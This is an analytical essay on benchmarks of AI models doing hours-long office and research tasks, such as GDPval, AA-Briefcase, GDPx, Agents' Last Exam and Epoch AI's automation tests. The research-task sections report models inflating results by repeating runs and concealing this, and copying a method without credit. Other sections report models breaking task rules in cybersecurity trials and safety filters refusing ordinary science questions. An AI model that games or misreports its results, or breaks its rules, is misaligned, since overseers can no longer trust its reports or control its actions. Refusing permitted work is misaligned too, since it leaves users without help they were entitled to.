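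The conversion to minutes assumes that a GDPval task and a METR task that are equally hard for models take people equally long, but the evidence is against this. BRIDGE most often assigns GDPval tasks a length of 4 to 15 minutes, while professionals report a median of five hours for the published ones. A task rated at 20 minutes in BRIDGE is as hard for models as a 20-minute METR task, but it might take an accountant or an editor most of a day. Since so many GDPval tasks fall below 20 minutes on this scale, the estimate is compatible with high success on much five-hour office work.

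It isn't good evidence for that either, because the definition of success was generous. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored each result from 1 to 5 without seeing the professional's work, and Liu and colleagues counted a 4 as a success even though the instructions defined it as "close to meeting the requirements". Experience with the Remote Labor Index suggests that such a judge may pass far too much work. BRIDGE also had no GDPval results for any Claude model, so it predicted how well Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model by its estimate, would do on office tasks from how well that model fixed software.

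BRIDGE is more convincing on software. On a set of cybersecurity challenges with known human times, 92% of its estimates were between half and twice the actual time. For office work, the 20-minute figure is mainly evidence that a time horizon can be misleading when nobody has timed the tasks directly.

### How much time a partly reliable model saves

A model can save time well before anyone can trust it unchecked. Suppose that a model gets the five-hour bus study right 60% of the time, and that the planner needs an hour to check it. She always spends that hour, and 40% of the time she also has to do the whole study herself. Her expected time is

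1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 hours

which saves her two hours on average. In general, if a task takes t hours, a check takes c hours and the model succeeds with probability p, the expected human time is

c + (1 − p) × t

The model saves time whenever p is greater than c/t. With a one-hour check, even a 25% success rate would save the planner a little time on a five-hour task. The table shows her expected time at other success rates and checking times.

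| Success rate | 30-minute check | 1-hour check | 2-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 h 30 min | 4 h | 5 h |
| 60% | 2 h 30 min | 3 h | 4 h |
| 80% | 1 h 30 min | 2 h | 3 h |
| 95% | 45 min | 1 h 15 min | 2 h 15 min |

At a 95% success rate, most of the time the planner still spends on a task goes to checking. Further improvements in the model then save little time unless she trusts it enough to check less. The bus study may well need a two-hour check, since she would have to examine the choice of towns, the treatment of missing figures and the conclusion.

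Patwardhan and colleagues made the same calculation with GDPval's measured times, and found a much smaller saving. Their average task took 404 minutes, a check took 109 minutes and GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons. Including about four minutes for the model to work, the expected time is

4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 359 minutes

This is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model, which saves about 11% of the time. GPT-5's success rate was lower than the planner's 60%, and checking its work took 27% of the task's length instead of 20%. With GPT-4o, professionals would have lost time, because it won too rarely to make up for the time spent checking its work.

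Patwardhan and colleagues also considered a professional who keeps asking GPT-5 to try again until the work is good enough, which raised the speed-up to 1.39 times. One Useful Thing's 2025 newsletter article *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes this result as "forty percent faster and sixty percent cheaper". Expressed as savings, that is 28% of the time and 39% of the cost. The calculation assumes that every new attempt has the same 39% chance of success. GPT-5 tended to fail the same METR tasks repeatedly, and if office work is similar, trying again would help less than the calculation suggests. But a professional who explains what was wrong with the first attempt may get a better second one.

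The estimate is also out of date. With GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% and the same checking time, a single attempt would make the work about 1.9 times as fast. The estimate is strict too, because it assumes the professional redoes all the work that lost to a colleague's. If the professional instead accepted everything that experts had called usable, even GPT-5 would make the work about 2.2 times as fast. Repairing a weak draft is often quicker than starting again, which would save more time.

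These calculations assume that the planner's check finds every serious mistake. If she misses a quarter of the failed studies, her expected time falls from three hours to two and a half because she redoes fewer of them. She appears to save more time, but one study in ten goes to the council with a serious mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues leave the cost of such mistakes out of their estimate, and note that catastrophic mistakes can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

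## Office assignments with scattered files: AA-Briefcase, GDPx and Agents' Last Exam

GDPval's prompts supply the material each task needs, but in an office, finding that material is often a large part of the job. Suppose the planner's director asks for the bus study in a two-line email. The passenger data is somewhere on a shared drive, in several spreadsheets with conflicting figures. According to an old message, one town's ticket machines stopped counting teenagers for three months. The director doesn't mention that message, and a planner who misses it may reach the wrong conclusion.

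AA-Briefcase, GDPx and Agents' Last Exam all appeared in 2026 and give models assignments closer to office work with scattered files. Their best published results range from 3% to 46%, but they use different measures of success, so these figures can't be compared directly.

### AA-Briefcase

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test of 91 tasks from four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks. The projects cover data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. Specialists from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group developed the tasks over several months. The projects contain nearly 2,000 files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of the material is contradictory. A task can involve hundreds of files and might require a financial model, a board presentation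 or a design mock-up.

Each simulated week has up to five tasks, so a typical task may represent about a day of one person's work, though this is only a guess from the schedule. The model does every task in a separate run and never has to build on its own earlier work, so, unlike in DeliverBench, a mistake in the first week can't spoil the second.

Graders check each piece of work against a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria, which cover whether the model followed the instructions, found requirements hidden in the files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. Graders also compare pairs of models' work, once for quality of analysis and once for presentation. The rubric results and the two comparisons combine into an Elo rating, as used in chess.

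At launch in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria, but it met every criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria.

Wrong or unfinished analysis and bad formatting were common at every level, but other errors changed as models improved. Weaker models most often failed at basic execution: they overlooked relevant files, submitted unusable documents, or submitted nothing. Stronger models more often missed some of the requirements, including ones that appeared only in the source files. These failures are harder to notice than a missing document because a reviewer may need to know what the source files contain. For example, only someone who has read the messages about the ticket machines can see that a bus study doesn't account for them.

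Models that inspected their work also presented it better. On average, Claude Fable 5 looked at images of its finished files 21 times per task, Claude Opus 4.8 12 times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview about once every ten tasks. OpenAI's researchers had seen a similar benefit on GDPval when they prompted GPT-5 to inspect its files.

Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task, about 800 times as much as the cheapest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. That is much less than the cost of a day of a consultant's time, but because only 3% of tasks received full passes, each full pass cost about $1,000, not counting the cost of checking which tasks passed. In a follow-up later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the models were quick, averaging 11 minutes per task for GPT-5.5 and about 23 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8.

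Costs soon fell. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had taken the lead at $17.79 per task, versus a revised $22.30 for Claude Fable 5. At a lower effort setting, Opus 5 still beat Fable 5 and cost $10.41 per task. Opus 5's gains came mainly from meeting more criteria and from better analysis, but its presentation was still slightly worse than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

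In early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with a rating of 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1781. The margins of error of the first two overlap. Opus 5 was 158 points behind the leader. With that gap in chess, the stronger player would expect about 71% of the points, but the comparison is loose because this rating also includes the rubric score. The ratings are relative, so they can't be used to tell whether the rate of full passes has risen above 3%.

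### Why full passes are rare

In the earlier example of a contract analysis with 20 criteria, a 95% chance of meeting each one gave only a 36% chance of a full pass. In general, if a model has a probability p of meeting each of n independent criteria, its chance of a full pass is

full pass = p^n

The table gives the results for other combinations.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria | 40 criteria |
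|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

To fully pass 80% of tasks with 20 criteria each, a model would have to meet each criterion 98.9% of the time. Going from 95% to 98.9% means making less than a quarter as many mistakes.

Real criteria, like the subtasks in DeliverBench, aren't independent. A model that misreads the main spreadsheet will probably fail several criteria at once. The AA-Briefcase results show that failures cluster this way. If every task had 20 independent criteria and a model met each one 70% of the time, it would fully pass fewer than one task in 1,000. The strongest group of models met only about 40% to 55% of criteria, yet Claude Fable 5 fully passed about three tasks in 91. It must have met nearly all the criteria on a few tasks and missed many on a lot of the others.

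A careful person might also fail such a test. Someone who met each of 20 independent criteria 98% of the time would fully pass only two-thirds of tasks. The headline results of all three tests compare models with a rubric or a reference answer and don't include a professional's score. Claude Fable 5's 3% therefore doesn't show how far it was behind a consultant, who might have scored 90% or 40%. Criteria also differ in importance. The planner's contract analysis fails at its purpose if it misses a clause that lets the operator withdraw a route, but an inconsistent heading takes seconds to fix.

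On the other hand, the planner doesn't receive a marked rubric with the work. If a model meets 19 of 20 criteria, the repair may take her five minutes, but she has to check all 20 to find the one she needs to fix. Requiring a full pass can also be too lenient, because work can meet every criterion and still contain a serious error that the rubric doesn't cover. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, addresses this by giving no credit to work that meets every criterion but contains a material invented fact.

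The full-pass rate is therefore too strict a measure of whether a draft is useful. It is a fairer measure of whether someone could send the work out without reading it, but even then it would be more informative if the rubric separated criteria that make work unusable from those that make it slightly worse.

### GDPx and the private-equity deal

SemiAnalysis, a research firm specialising in chips and AI, published *GDPx* on 2 November 2026, and the best result on it was only 12%. The test has 206 tasks in 11 fields: chip design, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and the use of AI to improve AI. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say they chose these fields because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where advanced models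 bring high returns. They deliberately left out government, so the test doesn't cover the planner's kind of work.

The test's suppliers have a commercial interest in its results. Tamindir, a Turkish technology site, reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that the tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. Low scores in a field give developers a reason to buy more data about it. SemiAnalysis also sells its research by subscription. Under30CEO, a business site, reports that the firm accepted only suppliers whose work passed its quality checks on the first try. These checks can catch broken tasks, but they don't prevent a supplier from favouring tasks that models fail.

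One finance assignment is set in a simulated private-equity firm, a business that buys companies to sell them later at a profit. A fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The model starts with about 2,000 files and, like a junior employee on the deal, has to work out which files matter and then which figures to trust before it can do the analysis.

A model could also misread the price. If $880 million buys 62% of the shares, all the shares are worth about $1.42 billion. A model that takes $880 million as the value of the whole company will understate that value by 38% in every calculation that uses it. A junior employee who was unsure what the price covered could ask a colleague.

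Models did very badly on this kind of work. Only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, and every model scored zero in law. The table lists the three best overall scores.

| Model | Overall score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | $51.41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 |

Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, a French guide to the results, explains that some fields use pass-or-fail grades and others a continuous scale, so these scores aren't simply the share of tasks fully passed. The overall score averages three attempts per task and gives each field equal weight.

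Each task also has a default limit of eight hours on how long a model may run. Under30CEO calls the assignments "eight-hour expert tasks", but the limit isn't an estimate of human time, and some of the tasks could take a person much less or much more.

The models that scored zero in law are clearly not reliable enough to be given legal work unchecked, but the zeros don't show that they are incapable of it. The 11 fields average about 19 tasks each. If the legal tasks use pass-or-fail grades, a model with a true success rate of 15% would fail all 19 about 5% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same tasks add less information than new tasks would.

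In 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials in GDPx, models broke at least one of the task's rules, according to Tamindir. A grade for the finished work might not reflect this, but an employer would care about it even if the work were otherwise perfect.

### Agents' Last Exam

The broader *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields. A team led from the University of California, Berkeley, collected them with more than 250 professionals, who drew on work from their own careers (The Executive Brief, *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*). Yiyou Sun, one of the test's creators, says in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* that the team wanted to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027.

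In Agents' Last Exam, a program grades each result against a reference that the model can't see. One task is to calculate legal fees from a billing register under a jurisdiction's rules. Another is to download public data on lung cancer patients and analyse how survival varies with a particular gene. Many tasks require specialist software for engineering, animation or brain imaging, so the test involves less searching through office files than AA-Briefcase or GDPx. It also leaves out much work that requires judgement, because a program has to be able to check every result.

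The tasks fall into three difficulty tiers, called Near-Term, Full-Spectrum and Last-Exam. Sun and colleagues report that widely used combinations of model and harness fully pass, on average, less than 1% of tasks in the hardest tier. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the best overall rate at launch, 24.0%, so most of its passes almost certainly came from the two easier tiers.

Scores have risen considerably since then. The table combines the launch results with two Snorkel AI leaderboards, the archived *Agents' Last Exam* and the current *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Snorkel AI is a data company that helps fund the test. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that a full pass earns full credit.

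| Set of tasks | Model | Full passes | Average score | Average credit on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 42.8% | 25% |
| Archived, 147 tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% | 40% |
| v1.1, 122 tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% | 50% |
| v1.1, 122 tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% | 58% |

Part of the rise from 24% to 46% came from the change of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed about five percentage points more of the new set than of the old one, and GPT-6 Astra about eight points more. After subtracting this difference, the autumn's best model still scored roughly 14 to 17 points higher than June's best. Failed work also came closer to passing, which would make it quicker to repair if the user could tell where it went wrong.

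The v1.1 set includes 19 tasks in business and finance, but only two in law and one in the social sciences, so it provides little evidence about the planner's work. In Snorkel AI's separate tests of office work, Gemini 4 Argon completed 46% of the legal tasks and Grok 4.6 completed 25% of the finance tasks. The contrast with the zeros on GDPx suggests that results depend heavily on which legal or financial tasks a test contains and how strictly they are graded.

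### Scattered files and safety refusals

None of these tests isolates the effect of how long a task takes a person, and several other things lower models' scores, including the need to find information. For each criterion in AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis identified the smallest set of files a model would have to read to meet it. The strongest group of models met about 55% of the criteria that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

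These models therefore fell 60 points short of a perfect score on the criteria that needed five or more files, and 45 points short on those that needed none. Having to find and combine files seems to account for roughly a quarter of the 60-point shortfall. The true share could be higher, because searching through hundreds of files may also make a model miss instructions in the prompt and so fail criteria that need no files. It could be lower if criteria that draw on many files also require harder analysis.

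The performance of weaker models fell more than that of stronger ones as the number of files grew, so newer models improve partly by searching better. But better search alone won't produce full passes while models still fail nearly half of the criteria that depend only on the prompt.

Safety filters also lower some scores. Anthropic screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering, and either refused the flagged prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this affected about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, where the filters wrongly flagged ordinary science questions as dangerous. A user asking the same questions would have met the same refusals, so the refusals limit what the product can do, even if they aren't evidence of the model's ability.

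Diverting some tasks to Opus 4.8 had little effect on the overall result. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did entirely by itself and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over, for a combined rate of 22.0%. If it had done as well on the diverted tasks as on the others, its combined rate would have been less than a percentage point higher.

Refusals may have had a larger effect on GDPx. According to Tamindir, SemiAnalysis blames safety filters for some of the low scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields where the filters operate, GPT-6 Astra would rank first.

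Refusals can't explain most of the shortfall on GDPx. GPT-6 Astra averages 9.6% across 11 equally weighted fields, which adds up to about 106 points. Even if it scored zero in all three filtered fields, its average in the other eight would be only 13.2%. GPT-6 Astra leads in those eight fields, so no other model can have a higher average there.

### Harnesses and kw-bench

The harness's effect on scores ranges from almost none to large. In the v1.1 results of Agents' Last Exam, MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed 29.5% of tasks in both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. MBABench 2.0, which Snorkel AI also lists, tests building financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of its tasks in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT, or about 16 tasks compared with 8, so chance may account for part of the difference.

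*kw-bench* (Salapa, 2026) compared four harnesses on a single job that would take a team of tax specialists weeks. A fictional bicycle manufacturer expects an audit of its value-added tax (VAT) for 2021 to 2025, and its head of tax wants to know how wrong the filed returns were. The German factory often sells bicycles to another company in the group, which resells them to a customer, but the goods travel only once. EU rules exempt only one of the two sales from VAT, and which one depends on who arranges the transport and which VAT number the middle company quotes.

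The model has to trace 1,432 of these chains through partly linked records from three generations of accounting software. It then has to produce a register of the chains, a reconciliation to the cent, a file of corrections, a two-page memo and a program that staff can rerun every month. The records include traps, and the model is penalised for reporting errors that aren't there.

Salapa gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash two hours in each harness. It scored 0.54 out of 1 in OpenCode and 0.53 in micro-cc, which both work with any developer's models. In Claude Code and Codex, whose settings assume their own developers' models, it delivered nothing and scored zero. The harness made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 1.000 in Claude Code and 0.9986 in micro-cc, taking 25 and 22 minutes and costing less than $6 each time. A poor choice of harness can make a weaker model look useless,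 but it is a less convincing explanation when the best models fail in harnesses made for them, as they mostly did on GDPx.

The kw-bench result is also evidence that length is not the main obstacle in office work. Claude Opus 5.5 did several weeks of specialists' work almost perfectly, with evidence scattered over several systems, yet it scored only 12% on GDPx. But the kw-bench result comes from one invented case, and the several weeks is an estimate based on what specialists said about similar jobs. Salapa also mentions APEX-Accounting, a test of tasks such as reconciling accounts, where no model succeeded in all eight attempts on more than 2.6% of tasks. That is far from dependable, though it is compatible with a success rate of up to 63% on single attempts.

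The VAT case has several features that suit a model working with code. An adviser's memo sets out the rules exactly, and every chain has one correct treatment. The model can test its method against the filed returns and write a program to check that the totals agree. Salapa left out another case that specialists had suggested, in which a company wanted to know why certain accounts had turned positive, because there was nothing to test any explanation against. The planner's contract analysis shares some of the VAT case's advantages, since she can give the model the council's standard terms and ask it to quote every clause it relies on. For the bus study, she has no memo specifying which towns make a fair comparison, and she can't judge whether the model chose them well by running a program that checks the arithmetic.

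## Research tasks: Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

The planner's bus study is a small piece of original research, and professional researchers are best placed to judge such work. Epoch AI, which reviewed GDPval in February, studies trends in AI. In 2026 its staff gave models some of their own tasks and judged whether they would have accepted the results from a colleague.

### Anson Ho's three tasks

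Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, made the first attempt in February and describes it in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). He chose three tasks that were important to his work and that he expected to be difficult for models, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get a model to do it. He then forecast when a model would produce something he would use.

| Task | Human time | Result | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
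|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Several days | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about a forecasting survey | Not given | A readable draft with too many errors to be worth fixing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | About 2 hours | Main text copied to one site, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

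The economic model simulates how automation by AI might affect growth, and has more than forty adjustable parameters. Anthropic's Claude Code worked from the academic paper, the original website and a description of the graphs. Its copy looked good, but many of its predictions were far from the official ones. Ho could see this because the official predictions were already online. If Claude Code had been building a new model, he would have had nothing to compare its predictions with.

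For the article, Claude Opus 4.5 received the survey's questions and results, along with earlier articles to show the house style. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the questions, and explained the forecasters' mistakes with claims the data didn't support. Ho gave two rounds of feedback, about forty comments, as colleagues would on one of his own drafts. Claude fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho concluded that it would be easier to start again.

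The agents did just as badly at publishing an article, which is mostly copying and formatting. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy the whole text, so it scrolled down the page and read it from screenshots. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over a button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

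Ho expects models to master building the website before writing the article, even though he found the article easier than the website would be. He notes that METR's horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. A five-hour horizon on software would then be three to eight minutes on this kind of work, which may be why both agents failed at a two-hour chore.

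He could base only some of his forecasts on a trend. He assumed for the website that METR's 50% horizon would reach about a day by December. METR's November results put it at about a working week, so his 10% estimate now looks low, although it also reflected the site's complexity. He found no trend to extend for the article, so he relied on intuition. Judgement tasks often lack repeated measurements, so nobody can tell how fast models are improving at them.

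Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when models can do all three tasks. For example, if a model could write better questions for Epoch AI's podcast than the staff do, the difficult part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

### The October test

Ho's trial used a few models, and he was the only judge. In October, Epoch AI expanded it into a more systematic test, the Epoch Automation Reports. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

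Staff scored the work with rubrics based on the standards they apply to each other. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

The summary groups the tasks by type, not by how long they take a person, but writing a short research report or designing an experiment is likely to take several hours or more. The test is therefore close to the five-hour question, and a model passes a task only if someone can use its first attempt without repairs. The best models passed none of the 11 tasks. A model that produced acceptable work 24% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing all of them. The result all but rules out 80% reliability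 on this kind of work, but 11 tasks are too few to distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 20%.

Hong and colleagues warn that scoring 65% on the rubric doesn't mean being 65% of the way to automation, because models may be meeting the easier criteria. In the bus study, a model could meet every criterion for sources, arithmetic and layout but still choose the wrong towns.

The standard may also be stricter than it sounds. Ho usually gets many comments on his own drafts, so a first attempt that needs revision is normal at Epoch AI. The summary gives no overall score for people doing the tasks under the same conditions. A new employee with one attempt and nobody to ask might also have had much of the work sent back. But the one direct comparison that Hong and colleagues describe favours the person. Given many examples of Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a graphic cluttered with too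 much information, while a staff designer made a clean, simple chart.

Performance depended on how clearly the task was defined. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples or use judgement. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, struggled even with well-defined tasks.

In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including two newly released ones. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. Models may still be improving, since one could go from meeting 65% of a rubric to 90% without reaching that standard.

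### An experiment with too small a budget

The most instructive failure came from a small pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test how well other models performed. Astra set a token budget, which limits how much text each model can produce, including its working. The budget was too low for these models, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

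This mistake can change how models rank as well as lower their scores. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly when it finishes, but works at such length that the limit cuts off 30% of its runs. Its measured score is 63%. A weaker model that gets 75% right when it finishes, and loses only 5% of its runs, scores 71%. The experiment would rank the weaker model higher, even if every later calculation were correct.

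A model doing the bus study could make the same kind of mistake by treating a gap in the faulty ticket machines' passenger counts as a real fall in travel. The spreadsheet would still add up, and the chart would match it.

Someone who suspects a problem like Astra's can easily confirm it by rerunning a few of the failed attempts with a larger budget and seeing whether answers appear. Suspecting it is harder, because a reader of the finished write-up sees a surprising result with a number attached, which a good experiment can also produce. To find the error, the reader has to open the records of individual runs, notice that they stop mid-argument, and know roughly how much text these models need.

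Checking at that depth can use up all the time the model saves. By the formula given earlier, a five-hour study with a 60% success rate and a one-hour check takes a person three hours on average. If finding design errors takes three hours of reading the underlying records, the average rises to five hours, the same as doing the study without the model. Someone still has to fix the errors after that. Correcting a wrong figure in a table takes a minute, but if the experiment used the wrong budget, someone has to run it again and rewrite the conclusions.

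A harness could flag runs that hit their limit, which would make this mistake easy to catch. But an automatic check catches only the errors that someone thought of beforehand, and many errors in original research are specific to the study and so hard to list in advance.

### A task that models can now do

Epoch AI has removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because a model can do it. Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on its first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work.

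"Most of the time" is enough here because a researcher who knows the data can see within seconds whether a basic chart is right.

Dropping solved tasks also affects how to read future scores. If a twelfth task with a perfect score had stayed in, and every task counted equally, the leaders' average would have been about 68%. The difference is small, but it will grow as more tasks are dropped. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average on the remaining tasks could stay near 65% for years while models take over more of the work. The number and kind of tasks removed would then measure progress better than the average.

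### Papers judged by the original authors

Making a basic chart is one step in a research project. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole projects by giving them the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering and wrote up their results. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result.

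The researchers spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs to find out why, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes several failings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. Both finished with hours to spare and had spent less than half of their budget for using the model, although the instructions encouraged them to use it. The agents also broke some explicit rules.

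The agents reviewed their own drafts as they worked and raised many of the objections that the experts made later. But the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings and continuing in the same unpromising direction. A person who found the same problems might have run a different experiment.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the field's leading conferences reject most submissions anyway. The original authors know the question better than anyone, which helps them find errors, but they had already chosen one way of answering it and may have undervalued another. The logs are stronger evidence than the verdicts, because an agent that leaves half its budget unused after its own reviews have found serious problems is doing poor research by any standard.

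### Inventing a method

Epoch AI ran another test of whole projects, measuring the agent's success with a score instead of a reviewer's judgment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training method for language models. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

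Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method, apparently copied from existing techniques, achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and left out gains that came only from repeating runs, the figure fell to 15%.

Both models also overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a method makes no difference, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the average run. The models' records showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its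 own.

Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In each case, anyone who wants to use the results needs to check every claim against the records.

A shortage of ideas explains only part of the failure. Later models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. So carrying out a known idea was also difficult, at least when it meant working through early failures.

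### Finding answers in specialist sources

The planner has to find the passenger figures before she can analyse anything. Systems that search the web and write answers with citations should be good at this. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes how a team at Peking University tested such systems in May 2026 with questions that students wrote in their own disciplines.

The test, QuestBench, has 256 questions in 14 fields of the humanities and social sciences, written by 85 students. Each question has a single answer that takes specialist knowledge to find but that anyone can verify in public sources. A law question may depend on the exact wording of one version of a statute, and a literature question on a particular edition or translation. Other reviewers checked that each answer was correct, that the grading criteria were clear, and that no simple search or giveaway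 detail led straight to the answer.

GPT-5.5 passed 57.58% of the questions, while the average for all 13 systems was 16.85%. If every system counts equally in that average, the other 12 averaged about 13%. This wide gap is a reason for some caution. No whole number of questions out of 256 comes to 57.58%, so the researchers may have scored GPT-5.5 on a different number of questions or combined several attempts.

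These rates are a poor guide to ordinary searches, because students designed the questions to be hard. Ho already uses GPT-5.2 instead of Google for most of his searches. QuestBench also doesn't test original research, since every answer already exists somewhere. But the way the systems failed is relevant to research. They used the wrong search terms, confused similar people or documents, or drew conclusions that the source didn't support, and the answer could still look well sourced. A planner who received an outdated passenger figure with a citation would have to open the source to discover the error.

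### Which parts of research models do well

Research involves very different tasks, so a single score hides which ones are hard. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories. It splits a task in two whenever models might plausibly automate the halves at very different times, and rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). The ratings are the authors' own impressions, but splitting tasks this way is useful for any research. The table applies this approach to the evidence so far.

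| Part of the work | Signs of ability | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Useful for everyday searches | Most systems failed most of QuestBench's specialist questions |
| Writing code | Agents did all the engineering for both of Kirgis and colleagues' projects | Ho's economic model gave wrong predictions |
| Analysing data and making charts | Basic charts are usually acceptable | Cluttered graphics that don't make a point |
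| Choosing a question | Models suggest promising directions | Agents quickly gave up their most ambitious aims |
| Designing a test | No clear success | Astra's token budget |
| Responding to problems | Agents' own reviews found many real flaws | They added caveats and kept the same approach |
| Reporting results | Fluent, detailed write-ups | Inflated gains and unacknowledged sources |

Models do best on tasks that give quick feedback, for instance when a program crashes or a total doesn't match. Tasks that involve choosing or designing something give little feedback until the end, and may not give any even then. METR found that none of the evaluations its models designed was useful, which fits this pattern.

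To avoid flaws, a model has to both notice them and act on what it notices. Astra seems not to have realised that its budget was too low. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test identified many of their problems but didn't act on them. Fable 5 and Sol knew that repeating runs would inflate their scores and did it anyway. A harness that asks the model to review its own work might help with failures like Astra's. It would probably do little for the others, because those models already knew about the problems.

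A person can work around some of this by keeping the design and delegating the rest. The planner might spend an hour choosing the towns and deciding how to treat missing years, let a model collect the figures and draw the charts, and write the conclusion herself. If collecting and charting normally take three of her five hours, and checking them takes one, she saves two hours without relying on the model's judgement about what to study. But the design can't be fully separated from the rest. The gap in the ticket data would come up while the model was collecting figures, and recognising that it matters takes the same judgement as choosing the towns.

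### What would show the gap closing

Higher average scores on Epoch AI's rubrics would be weak evidence of reliability, because models could raise them by improving at the parts they already do well. Much stronger evidence would be Epoch AI removing a research-design task from its test for the same reason it removed the chart task. A rising share of full passes would also be informative, especially if compared with the results of new employees given the same files and one attempt.

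Another sign would be experts spending less time checking. If they could read an agent's paper, accept its claims and later find nothing wrong in the logs, they could skip the logs next time. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues and by Owen and Bye, the records showed problems that a reader of the finished work could easily have missed.

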